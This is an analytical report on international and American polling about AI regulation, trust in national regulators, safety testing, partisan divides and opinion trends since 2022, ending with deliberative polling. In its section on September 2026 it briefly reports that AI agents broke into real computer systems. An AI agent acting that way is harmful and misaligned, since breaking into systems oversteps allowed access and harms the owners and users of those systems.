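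Overall, 23% of Turks trusted the US on AI. If everyone had either a favourable or an unfavourable view, the share with a favourable one, f, would follow from

23% = (f × 57%) + ((1 − f) × 12%), which gives f ≈ 24%

If twice as many Turks liked the US, and trust within each group stayed the same, the national trust figure would rise to about 34% without any change in American AI policy. A trade dispute or a new president could also change that figure.

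Most people probably don't know enough about AI laws to compare one country's with another's. In the Melbourne survey, the share who knew of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic, where the EU's AI Act applies, to 49% in China.

Age differences fit the same explanation. In 19 countries, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China on AI (54% to 21% in Spain), and younger people in most countries also like China more in general. A general opinion of a country can still be a reasonable guide for someone who has no other information, because a person who thinks a government lies about other things has some reason to doubt what it says about AI.

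### Two figures for American trust

In 2025, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. According to Stanford HAI, an average of 54% did. Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and lowest in the US, at 31%, below the 44% that Pew found there.

The questions' wording is a likely reason for this gap. Pew asked about trust in "the United States", which could include courts, state governments and American institutions generally, while Ipsos asked about the government. People may also think their government could regulate AI effectively but not responsibly. The news can't explain the gap, because Pew interviewed Americans from 24 to 30 March, during Ipsos's survey of 21 March to 4 April.

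Pew's scale also made it easier to report trust, since someone with a little trust could choose "some" in Pew's survey but not agree with Ipsos' statement. In Pew's survey, 37% of Americans had some trust in the US to regulate AI, and only 8% had a lot. The samples differed too, because Pew recruits its American panel at random and Ipsos interviewed people online.

Pew's figure was also higher in 13 of the other 20 countries that both surveys covered, including Canada (64% against 40%) and Germany (70% against 49%). But Ipsos' figure was higher in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina (61% against Pew's 33% in Argentina). Pew interviewed people in these three countries face to face, so Ipsos' online samples may have missed poorer people with less trust in the state. This can't fully explain the differences, because Pew also interviewed people face to face in India, Turkey and South Africa and found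 more trust there than Ipsos did.

Americans probably have little trust in their government to regulate AI, since the US ranked near the bottom in both surveys. Argentina's position is highly uncertain.

Countries with low trust in government on AI don't always show high support for independent testing. In the Ipsos polling, only 32% of Japanese respondents trusted their government on AI, yet Japan had the lowest support for testing by independent experts in the 2023 Deltapoll survey. Singapore had the highest trust in its government and tied with Britain for the highest support for independent testing.

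The Ipsos country figures on this question don't include China. KPMG lists China among six countries where 65% to 90% of people had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. This confidence is different from trust in the government to regulate AI, and a government that uses AI may itself need a regulator.

### Who people say should regulate

The Melbourne survey asked separately about five possible regulators:

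| AI should be regulated by | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Agree, among those with a view (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% | 89% |
| Industry, government and existing regulators together | 71% | 17% | 12% | 86% |
| Government or existing regulators | 69% | 17% | 14% | 83% |
| Industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 78% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% | 81% |

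Respondents could agree with any number of these five statements. The percentages in the first column add up to 345%, so respondents agreed with about 3.5 statements on average. At least 34% agreed both that government should regulate AI and that industry should. Some of them may want companies to check their own products and officials to check the companies, while others may have agreed with every statement they were shown.

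Support for international rules ranged from 60% to 86% across the 47 countries, and they were the most popular option in most of them. People in most countries also preferred regulation by national government, or by government and industry together, to self-regulation or a dedicated regulator. Almost every option had majority support in almost every country, so countries differ mostly in how many bodies people endorse.

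KPMG suggests that people favour international law because AI companies operate across borders. That's plausible, but favouring international law doesn't show that people would give up national control for it. When Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose, international rules beat national ones by only 2.9 points.

An independent regulator ranked surprisingly low, given how popular testing by independent experts is. This is partly because more people were neutral about it. Among those who took a side, it came ahead of industry. The word "dedicated" may also have suggested a new and costly agency, and a regulator has powers that outside experts don't.

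Independence may matter less to people than other safeguards do. Assurance by an independent third party was the least popular of the survey's eight safeguards, at 74%. The other seven each scored at least 82%, including clear accountability when something goes wrong and the ability of humans to override the system.

### American leadership and international partners

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) tested whether Americans who want the US to lead reject international control of AI. The three researchers work at RAND, an American research organisation, and used its national survey panel to survey 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025.

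On a ten-point scale, 78% of respondents rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% rated it 10. For the importance of American leadership in AI, 72% gave a rating of at least 6. The same share rated their concern at 6 or higher if China were to lead.

The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could choose one answer: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose another answer, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

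Sargent and colleagues treat respondents who chose "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some may instead have meant it literally, because they distrusted every candidate on the list. In the study's statistical model, people who thought monitoring more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above", which gives some support to the no-opinion interpretation.

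People who placed more importance on American leadership were more likely to choose either a multinational partnership or the US government over "none of the above", and the effect was only slightly stronger for the US government. In the model, each extra point on the importance rating raised the odds of choosing the partnership by about 18% (coefficient b = 0.162) and the US government by about 26% (b = 0.231). These percentages come from e^b, the factor by which each extra point multiplies the odds.

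Worry about China had a stronger effect. Its coefficients were 0.135 for the US government and −0.046 for a multinational partnership, a difference of 0.181. With everything else in the model held equal, the odds that someone who rates their concern at 10 chooses the US government over a multinational partnership are about 2.5 times the odds for someone who rates it at 5 (e^(5 × 0.181) ≈ 2.5). This estimate is rough because the coefficient for multinational partnerships wasn't statistically significant.

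Wanting America to lead seems compatible with accepting international partners, but fear of China makes them less attractive. The two partnerships also differ considerably, since a public-private partnership could be entirely American. Some respondents may have taken a "multinational partnership" to mean a group of multinational companies. Respondents were also asked who should run advanced AI, and they may want someone else to test it.

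### What this means for shared testing

One way governments could share safety testing is mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's test results. This requires a lot of trust. In the case of the US and China, at most 13% of Americans trust both countries' regulators, because only 13% trust China's. In Japan the maximum is 7%, while in Nigeria at least 58% of people trust both.

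It could be hard to win support for mutual recognition even among allies, since only 33% of Germans and 37% of Britons trust the US to regulate AI. The EU is more widely trusted, at least outside Latin America, where only 26% of Brazilians and 31% of Argentines trust it.

The other way is joint testing, where experts from several countries examine the same system and can check each other's work. People don't have to trust China to accept a test that their own country's experts helped to run. Sargent and colleagues describe proposals for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would inspect the sites where companies train AI models. Inspections are most useful when the parties don't trust each other, so low trust in China could be a reason to support them.

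Who runs the tests could matter as much as which countries take part. In the Melbourne survey, 78% of people in advanced economies and 88% in emerging ones had at least moderate confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest. The figures for national governments were 58% and 65%. A joint testing body led by scientists might therefore start with more public trust than one led by government officials.

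None of these surveys asked whether people would accept a test result from abroad. A pollster could tell each randomly chosen group that a new AI system had passed a safety test run by either their own government, a foreign government, a joint team or a UN body, and then ask whether companies should be free to release it.

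## Party and ideology

Americans barely disagree by party about requiring AI safety tests. They disagree more about pausing AI development, and more still about whether they trust the United States to regulate AI.

The table combines Verasight's June 2026 survey, the September 2026 Politico poll as The Blaze reports it, and Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a chapter of its 2025 study of 25 countries. The row on a pause compares 2024 Kamala Harris voters with 2024 Donald Trump voters.

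| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety-test results (Verasight) | 90% | 88% | 2 |
| Independent third parties must review the most powerful systems (Verasight) | 91% | 87% | 4 |
| Government may block a system found to pose a risk (Verasight) | 83% | 80% | 3 |
| Government has the final say in safety disputes (Verasight) | 53% | 52% | 1 |
| Pause AI development (The Blaze) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
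| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 36% | 54% | −18 |

### Whether to regulate

If about a third of Verasight's sample belonged to each party, chance alone could produce a gap of around 4 points, so the small differences on testing may not be real. The parties could still differ in how strongly they feel, because these percentages combine strong and weak supporters.

Democrats were as willing as Republicans to give the government the final say, even though a Republican was running it at the time. The party difference was clearer when Verasight asked about the government's actual dispute with Anthropic. Of all respondents, 30% trusted the government more to judge whether a model was safe and 14% trusted Anthropic more. Among Republicans, the figures were 38% and 9%. Democrats also leaned towards the government, but no group did so more than Republicans.

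Lundgren and Tallberg found similarly little division in their seven-country survey of December 2025. In their statistical model of the seven-point regulation item, people on the left scored 0.09 points above people in the centre, and people on the right scored 0.04 below. Neither difference is statistically significant, nor is the 0.12-point difference between people with high and low trust in their government. Age mattered much more, as people aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points above those under 35.

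Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left in the choice experiment would prefer government rules over rules from technology firms more strongly than people on the right would. The difference was modest.

The model may understate the effect of ideology, partly because it holds perceived risk constant. If being on the left makes people see AI as riskier, and that makes them want regulation, the model counts this as an effect of risk. Suppose the share of people who see AI as a risk rather than an opportunity were 20 points higher on the left than on the right. In the model, support for regulation is 0.63 points higher among such people, so this would add about 0.13 points (0.2 × 0.63) to the gap between left and right. The gap would double to 0.26, which is still small on a seven-point scale.

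The model also estimates one gap between left and right for all seven countries together. A gap of 0.5 points in three countries and a reversed gap of 0.15 in the other four would average out to

(3 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.15) / 7 ≈ 0.13

which is what the survey found. The left and right could therefore disagree quite a lot in some countries without the pooled result showing it.

### What counts as left and right

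Pollsters measure ideology in different ways. Verasight grouped Americans by party, while the Politico poll grouped them by their 2024 vote, which left non-voters out of the comparison. For its international comparisons, Pew Research Center grouped people by where they placed themselves on a left-right scale. In Europe, it also compared people who viewed a right-wing populist party favourably with people who didn't.

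Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by averaging the answers to three questions, on income equality, public or private ownership, and the responsibility of government. They counted scores of 1 to 3 as left and 5 to 7 as right.

These methods can put the same person on opposite sides of the left-right divide. A Reform UK supporter who wants more equal incomes and a nationalised water industry would be on the populist right in Pew's data but could be on the left in Lundgren and Tallberg's. If such people are common, an economic index will miss divisions over immigration, national sovereignty or distrust of elites, any of which might affect opinions about AI.

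The index is hardest to interpret in China. People in Britain who favour public ownership and a larger role for government usually want to change the country, while people in China who give the same answers may be endorsing the existing system. The labels also have different meanings in Chinese politics, where "left" often suggests attachment to the socialist tradition and a strong state, and "right" suggests support for markets and sometimes for political liberalisation.

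Chinese parties don't compete for votes by offering different AI policies. If the Chinese "left" supported AI regulation more than the "right" did, the most likely reason would be a disagreement over state control, which isn't much like the argument between Democrats and Republicans.

### How fast to go

Americans were more divided over a pause. The Blaze reports that 58% of Harris voters wanted one and 28% wanted development to continue, while Trump voters split 44% to 40%. If each candidate's voters made up about a third of the sample, the 14-point gap in support for a pause has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 4-point lead for a pause among Trump voters could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to describe them as evenly divided.

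People who voted for neither Trump nor Harris were less sure what they wanted. Among Trump voters, 16% answered "don't know", compared with 13% of Harris voters and 22% of the whole sample, so the share among everyone else must have been above 22%. A party comparison leaves out these people, whom a campaign could most easily win over.

Competition with other countries may partly explain Trump voters' reluctance. According to Irtafax, nearly half of them thought the US shouldn't fall behind on AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

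Party divides were smaller in Europe and Canada, where concern about the pace of AI development largely crossed party lines, according to Dima (2026) in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*. Parties could still differ by several points, and the margin of error is wider for one party's supporters than for a whole country. Europeans do divide by ideology on other AI questions. Sacchi and Buzzelli's 11-country survey in Social Europe found that the left wanted stricter rules for AI at work.

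#### Is the left more hostile to AI?

A 2026 survey by the polling company Mandate also found a contrast between English-speaking countries and continental Europe. It covered nearly 14,000 people in the US, the UK and seven other European countries. Social Europe reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Among progressive voters in the US and the UK, the figure was as high as 57%. Comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers. The article concludes that left-wing hostility to AI is an Anglo-American phenomenon.

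Much of this could be a difference between countries rather than between their left-wing voters. At most 57% of progressives were negative about AI, which is 7 points more than Americans in general and 11 points more than Britons in general. Americans and Britons were in turn 15 and 11 points more negative than continental Europeans, gaps at least as large, so an American progressive may dislike AI mainly because Americans tend to. YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* reports the same contrast from a separate survey.

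Positive and neutral answers can also easily dominate where many people are undecided. In Hungary 45% of all respondents were neutral or didn't know, and in Poland 43%. So the results show only that the left in those countries hasn't turned against AI, not that it is enthusiastic about it.

Social Europe suggests that AI's costs are more visible in America. There, 63% of people said a data centre next door would be bad news, compared with roughly 21% to 32% in the European countries. Americans and Britons also used chatbots less than many Europeans. Weekly use was 47% in America and 37% in Britain, compared with 65% in Spain.

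None of these figures measures support for rules, because someone who thinks AI is harming society may want a ban, a tax, or no action by a government they distrust. The article argues that people in both places want rules, but that Americans and Britons want to restrain a technology they already consider harmful, while continental Europeans want safeguards on one they haven't yet judged.

### Whom to trust

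Party matters most when pollsters name a possible regulator. In Pew's American survey, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Republicans are usually more skeptical of federal regulation than Democrats, but Pew interviewed Americans in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, and many of them were probably saying how they felt about his administration.

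If so, the gap should shrink or reverse when a Democrat next becomes president. Opinion on testing should be steadier, because people can support independent review without trusting the president.

People abroad seem to have reacted to the American government in a similar way. In 15 countries, people on the right trusted the US to regulate AI more than people on the left did, including in eight of the ten European countries that Pew surveyed:

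| Trust in | Respondents in | Left, or party's non-supporters | Right, or party's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US | Australia | 15% | 53% |
| The US | Spain | 21% | 45% |
| The EU | Netherlands | 85% | 61% |
| The EU | Germany (by support for the AfD) | 78% | 43% |

Supporters of right-wing populist parties generally trusted the US more than other Europeans did. Pew found this difference among supporters of Reform UK, France's National Rally, Spain's Vox, the Alternative for Germany (AfD) and parties in five other countries. Supporters of some of these parties also trusted the EU less.

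These parties tend to be hostile to the EU generally, so their distrust may have little to do with AI. The reason hardly matters to a European government, though. An AfD supporter could want powerful AI tested before release, as a Green voter might, and still object to a testing agency in Brussels. Even so, a surprisingly large minority of AfD supporters (43%) trusted the EU on AI, and so did most people on the Dutch right.

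### Is the issue too new?

Voters often adopt the positions of politicians they already support. Until recently, AI hardly featured in party platforms in Europe or the US, so voters had few party positions to follow. If that explains the small partisan divides over regulation, the divides should grow once party leaders take opposing positions.

Some evidence fits this. The American divide over a pause appeared in a month when politicians were taking sides. The Blaze reports that Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, proposed a ban on developing superintelligence in September 2026, and that Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. In Europe, a prominent call for caution came from the centre-right. Dima reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, offered to support the industry's efforts to control the pace of frontier development. A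 conservative German voter therefore had less reason than a Trump voter to see a slowdown as the other side's idea.

An older American poll also found no partisan divide on a similar question. It was run by America's New Majority Project, which polls voters and advises on political messages, and 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. The group sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", labels that suggest it leans right. The poll is undated, but it came after the White House published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in 2022.

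But limiting rapid development is a milder proposal than a pause, so the party gap may come from what the polls asked rather than when they asked it. Republicans may have opposed a pause all along, because it costs businesses more than a safety test does. American parties are also further apart than most European ones on many subjects, which could produce the same contrast between the US and Europe even if AI were an old issue. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after party leaders took sides.

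### Does risk matter more than ideology?

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that opinions on AI regulation depend on how people perceive AI's risks, not on their politics. In their model, the 0.63-point gap between people who see AI as a risk and those who see it as an opportunity is nearly five times the gap between left and right.

People at the midpoint of the risk scale supported regulation 0.21 points less than those who saw AI as an opportunity. If worry alone drove support for regulation, their support should have fallen between that of people who saw AI as an opportunity and that of people who saw it as a risk. Many of them may have chosen the middle of both scales because they had no firm opinion on either question.

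The survey measured risk perception and support for regulation at the same time, so it can't show which came first. A person who already wants to restrain technology companies may describe AI as risky for that reason.

The Politico poll allows a rough test of whether risk perception can account for the American party gap. The figures come from The Blaze, and the last row is the remainder:

| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Trump voters | Harris voters |
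|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate | 27% | 29% |
| Lower, none or don't know | 39% | 28% |

Voters' answers about risk cannot fully explain the 14-point gap between Trump and Harris voters on a pause. Among Trump voters, 61% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 72% of Harris voters, an 11-point gap. If support for a pause depended only on which of the four risk answers a voter chose, the gap on a pause could be at most 11 points. It would reach 11 if everyone who saw at least a moderate risk wanted a pause and nobody else did.

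The link between perceiving a risk of extinction and wanting a pause must be fairly loose, since only 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause even though 61% saw at least a moderate risk. If seeing a moderate risk made people 50 points more likely to want a pause, the difference in perceived risk would account for only 5 or 6 points of the 14-point gap in support for one. Sampling error makes all these figures approximate, and people may want a pause because of other dangers, such as job losses. Still, Americans who are equally afraid of extinction may disagree about a pause because of their politics.

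Risk perception therefore explains support for rules in general better than ideology does, but it doesn't fully explain support for a pause. A Trump voter can think AI is dangerous and conclude that America should build it first rather than pause.

### Adding a politician's name, or China

Verasight ran an experiment that can show what happens when an issue becomes attached to a party. It asked respondents about a proposal by Sanders to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, but told only a randomly chosen group that the proposal was his.

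Republican support was 59% without the name and 48% with it. Overall support fell from 69% to 64%. If about a third of the sample was Republican, the margin of error on the 11-point fall is roughly 10 points, so the fall is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The margin of error on the 5-point overall fall is about 5 points.

Taking half of a company's stock is very different from testing its products, and conservatives have more obvious reasons to dislike it. Even so, nearly half of Republicans supported the stock proposal under Sanders' name. A politician's name might affect support for testing less than it affected support for that proposal, because people in both parties already favour testing, or more, because so few of them have thought about it. The Americans for Responsible Innovation poll of Republican voters doesn't show which is true, because it mentioned Trump to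 everyone before asking about federal testing.

*UK Compass* tested several ways of presenting AI regulation to British voters and found that only one, reining in the power of tech billionaires, united supporters of the left-wing Greens and the right-wing populist Reform UK. A majority of Reform voters preferred this argument to a pro-business alternative. But people who want to weaken billionaires might be satisfied with higher taxes or stricter competition law, neither of which involves checking AI systems for dangers.

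The argument that America might fall behind China has been more effective against restrictions. America's New Majority Project asked people whether they preferred limits on rapid AI development, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI:

| Preference | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |

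The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. The argument also worked on voters outside the right. Support for rapid development rose by 15 points among the Project's "New Majority" voters and by 14 in the whole sample, so other voters must have moved by a similar amount unless they were a very small group. Among Republicans, 47% saw Chinese leadership in AI as a greater danger than rapid American development, compared with 37% of Democrats.

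This probably overstates how much the argument would shift opinion in a real campaign. The same people answered twice, and some may have changed their answer because they could tell what the pollster was testing. Showing the argument to only a random half of the sample would have avoided this. Respondents also considered the case against limits without hearing a reply to it.

Fox News asked registered voters in a poll whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage potential risks to the US, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about 80% favoured careful development and about 20% favoured rapid development. Majorities across the groups in the poll chose careful development.

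## Has support changed since 2022

Since 2022, ChatGPT has appeared, hundreds of millions of people have started using AI, and politicians have begun to take sides on it. Any of these could have changed how many people want AI regulated.

To show a change in support, pollsters have to ask the same question in the same countries and recruit respondents the same way each time. Few figures on AI oversight meet all three conditions. For example, YouGov's British figure for testing by a government institute is higher than the figure from Deltapoll's earlier survey, but the questions differed, so the gap doesn't establish a rise.

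Even a perfect repeat gives a slightly different answer by chance. For two separate samples, the test is

margin of error on the change = 1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and n₁ are the share and the sample size the first time, and p₂ and n₂ the same the second time. With 1,000 people each time and support near 50%, each fraction is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. They add up to 0.0005, the square root is about 0.0224, and 1.96 times that is 0.044. A shift from 50% to 54% could therefore be chance.

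Weighting raises the threshold for a significant change to about 5.7 points if the design effect is 1.68, as in Annenberg's American survey. If 30 countries were tested and opinion had changed in none of them, one or two would still show a "significant" change at the 95% level. Chance probably also explains part of the largest change measured in any country.

Respondents can also interpret the same question differently over time. In early 2022, they might have taken "products and services using artificial intelligence" to mean voice assistants or film recommendations. By 2025, many would have thought of chatbots.

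### Nervousness jumped once

Ipsos has the longest annual series. Stanford HAI gives the average share of people who agreed with each statement:

| Products and services using AI... | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| make me excited | – | 54% | 53% | 53% |
| have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years | 60% | 66% | 66% | 67% |

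Nervousness about AI rose by 13 points between the first two waves and then stopped rising. It was 50% in the 2026 wave. Ipsos attributes the jump to the arrival of ChatGPT and thinks attitudes have shifted little since.

The set of countries has changed over the years, but that can't easily explain a jump of this size. If four of 30 countries were replaced and the other 26 stayed at an average of 39%, the overall average would reach only 47% even if everyone in the four new countries were nervous. The same swap could easily produce a small change, though. The four new countries would only have to average 65% to move the overall average from 50% to 52%.

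In the 2025 wave, whether excitement or nervousness about AI is ahead probably depends on whether the average includes China. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports 52% excited and 53% nervous across 30 countries, while Stanford HAI reports 53% excited and 52% nervous. The likely reason for the difference is that Stanford HAI's data include China, where people are unusually excited and fewer than half are nervous.

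Comparing each country with its own earlier results avoids this problem. Between 2022 and 2025, agreement that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. Ipsos interviewed 23,216 people in 30 countries in 2025, or about 770 per country. With samples of that size, the margin of error on a change is about 5 points, so the British rise is borderline and the other three are probably real.

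Nervousness rose most in India between 2024 and 2025, by 14 points, while excitement there rose by only 2. The rise in nervousness is too large to be due to chance alone, but the true rise may be smaller, because India is singled out here for having the largest change of all the countries.

None of the four statements is about rules. Ipsos also asked whether AI products should have to disclose that they use AI, and 79% agreed in 2025. Stanford HAI's chart has no earlier figures for this question.

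### The same 17 countries, two years apart

The Melbourne researchers first surveyed 17 countries in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and included all of them again in the 47-country survey at the end of 2024. They asked a selection of questions in the same way both times, of different people. This is the best available test of whether support for regulation has changed. KPMG reports these averages for the 17 countries:

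| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulation is needed | 71% | 71% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 50% | 41% |
| Would trust AI more if assurance mechanisms were in place | 72% | 80% |

Worry rose by 13 points, as much as nervousness did in the Ipsos series, although the two surveys used different questions and partly different countries. Support for regulation did not change. With roughly 17,000 people surveyed each time, the margin of error for the change in support is about one point, before accounting for weighting.

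Average support across the 17 countries held steady, but support may well have changed noticeably in some of them, with rises and falls offsetting each other. KPMG generally reports a difference only if it is at least 0.3 standard deviations, a cut-off meant to pick out changes large enough to matter. If attitudes follow a bell curve, support in a country could rise from 71% to almost 80%, or fall to just over 60%, without reaching that threshold.

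The average scores KPMG reports for the regulation item, 2.5 in 2022 and 2.6 in 2024, are too low for a seven-point scale on which 71% agreed. Even if everyone who agreed had chosen 5 and everyone else had chosen 1, the average would be 3.8. The researchers may have asked whether regulation is *not* needed and then reversed the answers. If so, a habit of agreeing with statements would have lowered the 71% rather than raised it, and might help explain why India's figure was so low in 2024. Whichever wording they used, a constant habit would affect both years equally and so would not distort the comparison over time.

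It's surprising that more worry didn't bring more support for regulation. If worried people were 20 points more likely than others to want rules, a 13-point rise in worry should have added 2.6 points to support (0.13 × 20), enough to detect in samples this large. In 2024, people with AI training were less likely than others to think regulation necessary, so if such training spread after 2022, it could have offset some of the effect of the added worry. It's also possible that much of the new worry was about things people don't expect a regulator to fix.

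Opinion of the existing rules hardly changed on average either, though the share of people who called them adequate fell in nine of the 17 countries. It fell most in Germany, from 41% to 31%.

### Are people warming to AI or cooling on it?

Ipsos and KPMG seem to contradict each other about benefits. In the Ipsos series, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% to 55% between 2022 and 2024. In the Melbourne data, the share who thought benefits outweighed risks fell from 50% to 41% over roughly the same period. (The rest of the Ipsos rise came in spring 2025, after the Melbourne team had finished interviewing.)

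Differences in wording probably explain much of this. Ipsos asked whether people agreed that AI products have more benefits than "drawbacks", which can mean annoyances as well as dangers. The Melbourne survey asked people to weigh the benefits against the "risks" for themselves, and let them say the two were balanced. Someone who finds chatbots both more useful and more frightening every year could become more positive on the first question and more negative on the second.

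KPMG's other results fit this explanation and suggest that fear of AI grew more than disappointment with it. Concern about risks grew in nine of the 17 countries and fell in none, while expected benefits stayed the same in most.

The percentages also make the cooling look larger than it was. In Brazil, the share who thought benefits outweighed risks fell from 71% to 44%, but the average answer fell only from 5.0 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Many Brazilians must have moved from just above the midpoint to the midpoint or just below it.

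Changes in the subject matter might also have contributed, because about a quarter of the 2024 respondents answered questions about generative AI, which few people could have used in 2022. But the effect on trust looks small. Across all 47 countries, 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 44% of those asked about generative AI. Leaving out the generative AI group would raise the total by less than a percentage point.

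### Did using AI change people's minds?

The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes the results as showing that people became less trusting and more worried as they adopted AI. KPMG suggests that people learned the technology's limits through experience, for example when a chatbot at work invented facts.

The country results don't fit this explanation very well. Employees' use of AI grew most in the US, Canada, Britain and Australia, from 34–37% to 58–66%, but willingness to rely on AI fell most in Japan (43% to 21%) and Brazil (67% to 53%). South Korea had one of the largest increases in companies' use of AI, and it was the only country where the share of people excited about AI rose, from 57% to 75%. People's ratings of their own understanding of AI didn't change on average, though they would probably have risen if people were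 learning much from experience. News coverage could have made people more worried whether or not they used AI.

The figures on use are also less comparable than those on opinion, so although use certainly spread, they don't show by how much. KPMG reports that the share of employees whose organisation uses AI rose from 34% to 71%. In 2022 employees could answer yes, no or don't know, but in 2024 they chose from a scale on which even "to a small extent" counted as use. An employee who would have said "don't know" in 2022 could easily have picked "to a small extent" in 2024. Employees' own reported use rose from 54% to 67%, but the survey measured that slightly differently each time too.

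### Is there a trend on testing?

No pollster appears to have repeated a cross-national question on safety testing. Deltapoll asked its two questions once, in October 2023, so it is unknown whether support for independent testing has since grown or shrunk in Britain, Japan or any of the other seven countries.

Repeating the survey would be fairly cheap. Another sample of 1,100 people in Britain would measure a change from 76% with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The new survey could reuse the question on independent experts unchanged. Answers to the question on a government-backed safety institute would be harder to compare, because several governments have since set one up.

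KPMG's question about assurance mechanisms (monitoring, human oversight and similar checks) provides the closest thing to trend data. The share of respondents who said such checks would make them more willing to trust AI rose in all 17 countries. In Canada, Britain and Finland, it rose from 69–74% to 81–84%.

That suggests demand for checks grew as trust fell. But the figure combines several mechanisms, so it doesn't show whether third-party assurance became more persuasive. It also measures what would reassure people, not what they want the law to require.

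Answers to forced-choice questions also seem stable. Ipsos (2026) describes the lean towards innovation over regulation in its 21-country survey for Google as consistent with earlier waves. YouGov twice asked the British public the same question about regulation that slows AI and got almost the same result. The polls were only a few months apart, too close together to show a trend, but they suggest that the question gets consistent answers.

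The 2026 Eurobarometer question on careful regulation will be a useful baseline if the Commission keeps the wording and the method.

### Before and after September 2026

In 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems, and in September the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace of development. No cross-national series has yet included the same question about oversight both before and after these events. The Politico poll took place only afterwards.

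Quinnipiac's question asking Americans whether AI will do more good or harm in daily life comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Answers changed little between March and late September. If both samples had about 1,200 people, a real shift of up to 4 points could have gone unnoticed. Opinion could also have risen and fallen between the two dates.

If Public First repeated its pause question next spring with 2,000 people in each country, it could detect a change of more than about 3 points. A drop would suggest that the September news had inflated support, though no one could be sure without a poll from before that news.

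#### What happened after Fukushima

Polling on nuclear power shows how far a single event can move opinion. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within weeks WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling firms, surveyed people in 47 countries. On average, support for nuclear energy fell from 57% to 49% and opposition rose from 32% to 43%. In Japan, support fell from 62% to 39%.

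This comparison is flawed as a measure of change because both sets of figures come from the same interviews, in which people reported their present view and the view they remembered holding before the accident. Some who had turned against nuclear power may have forgotten that they ever supported it. If so, support fell by more than the figures show.

How long the effect lasted depended on the country. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures before and after the Fukushima accident* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compared British and Japanese surveys from before and after the accident. British attitudes to nuclear power were stable, while acceptance in Japan collapsed along with trust in the country's nuclear safety regulation. In polls by the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, support for restarting reactors didn't reach a majority until February 2023, almost 12 years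 after the accident.

Opinion might follow the same pattern after an AI accident, shifting modestly in most countries but sharply and lastingly where people were harmed and blamed their own regulator. The incidents of 2026 were much less visible than the evacuation of a coastline, so a smaller effect would not be surprising. The comparison is limited because the nuclear polls measured acceptance of the technology. Demand for oversight could rise after an accident even among people who still want the technology, as it might among airline passengers after a crash.

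## What people say after learning and deliberating

People can change their minds about a technology after an accident, or after reading about it and talking it over. Many respondents to AI polls know little about the subject, and a deliberative poll is a way to find out what they would say with more time and information.

The full method works like this:

1. Researchers recruit a random sample of the public and survey it.
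2. Participants receive a briefing that sets out the arguments on each side.
3. They discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator.
4. The groups put questions to experts who disagree with each other.
5. Participants answer the survey again.
6. Ideally, a control group answers both surveys but does nothing in between.

The control group matters because opinions can shift for reasons unrelated to the event, such as a news story that weekend.

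Supporters of the method also make a moral case for it. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre, argues that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss it and understand the reasons for it.

### One forum from start to finish

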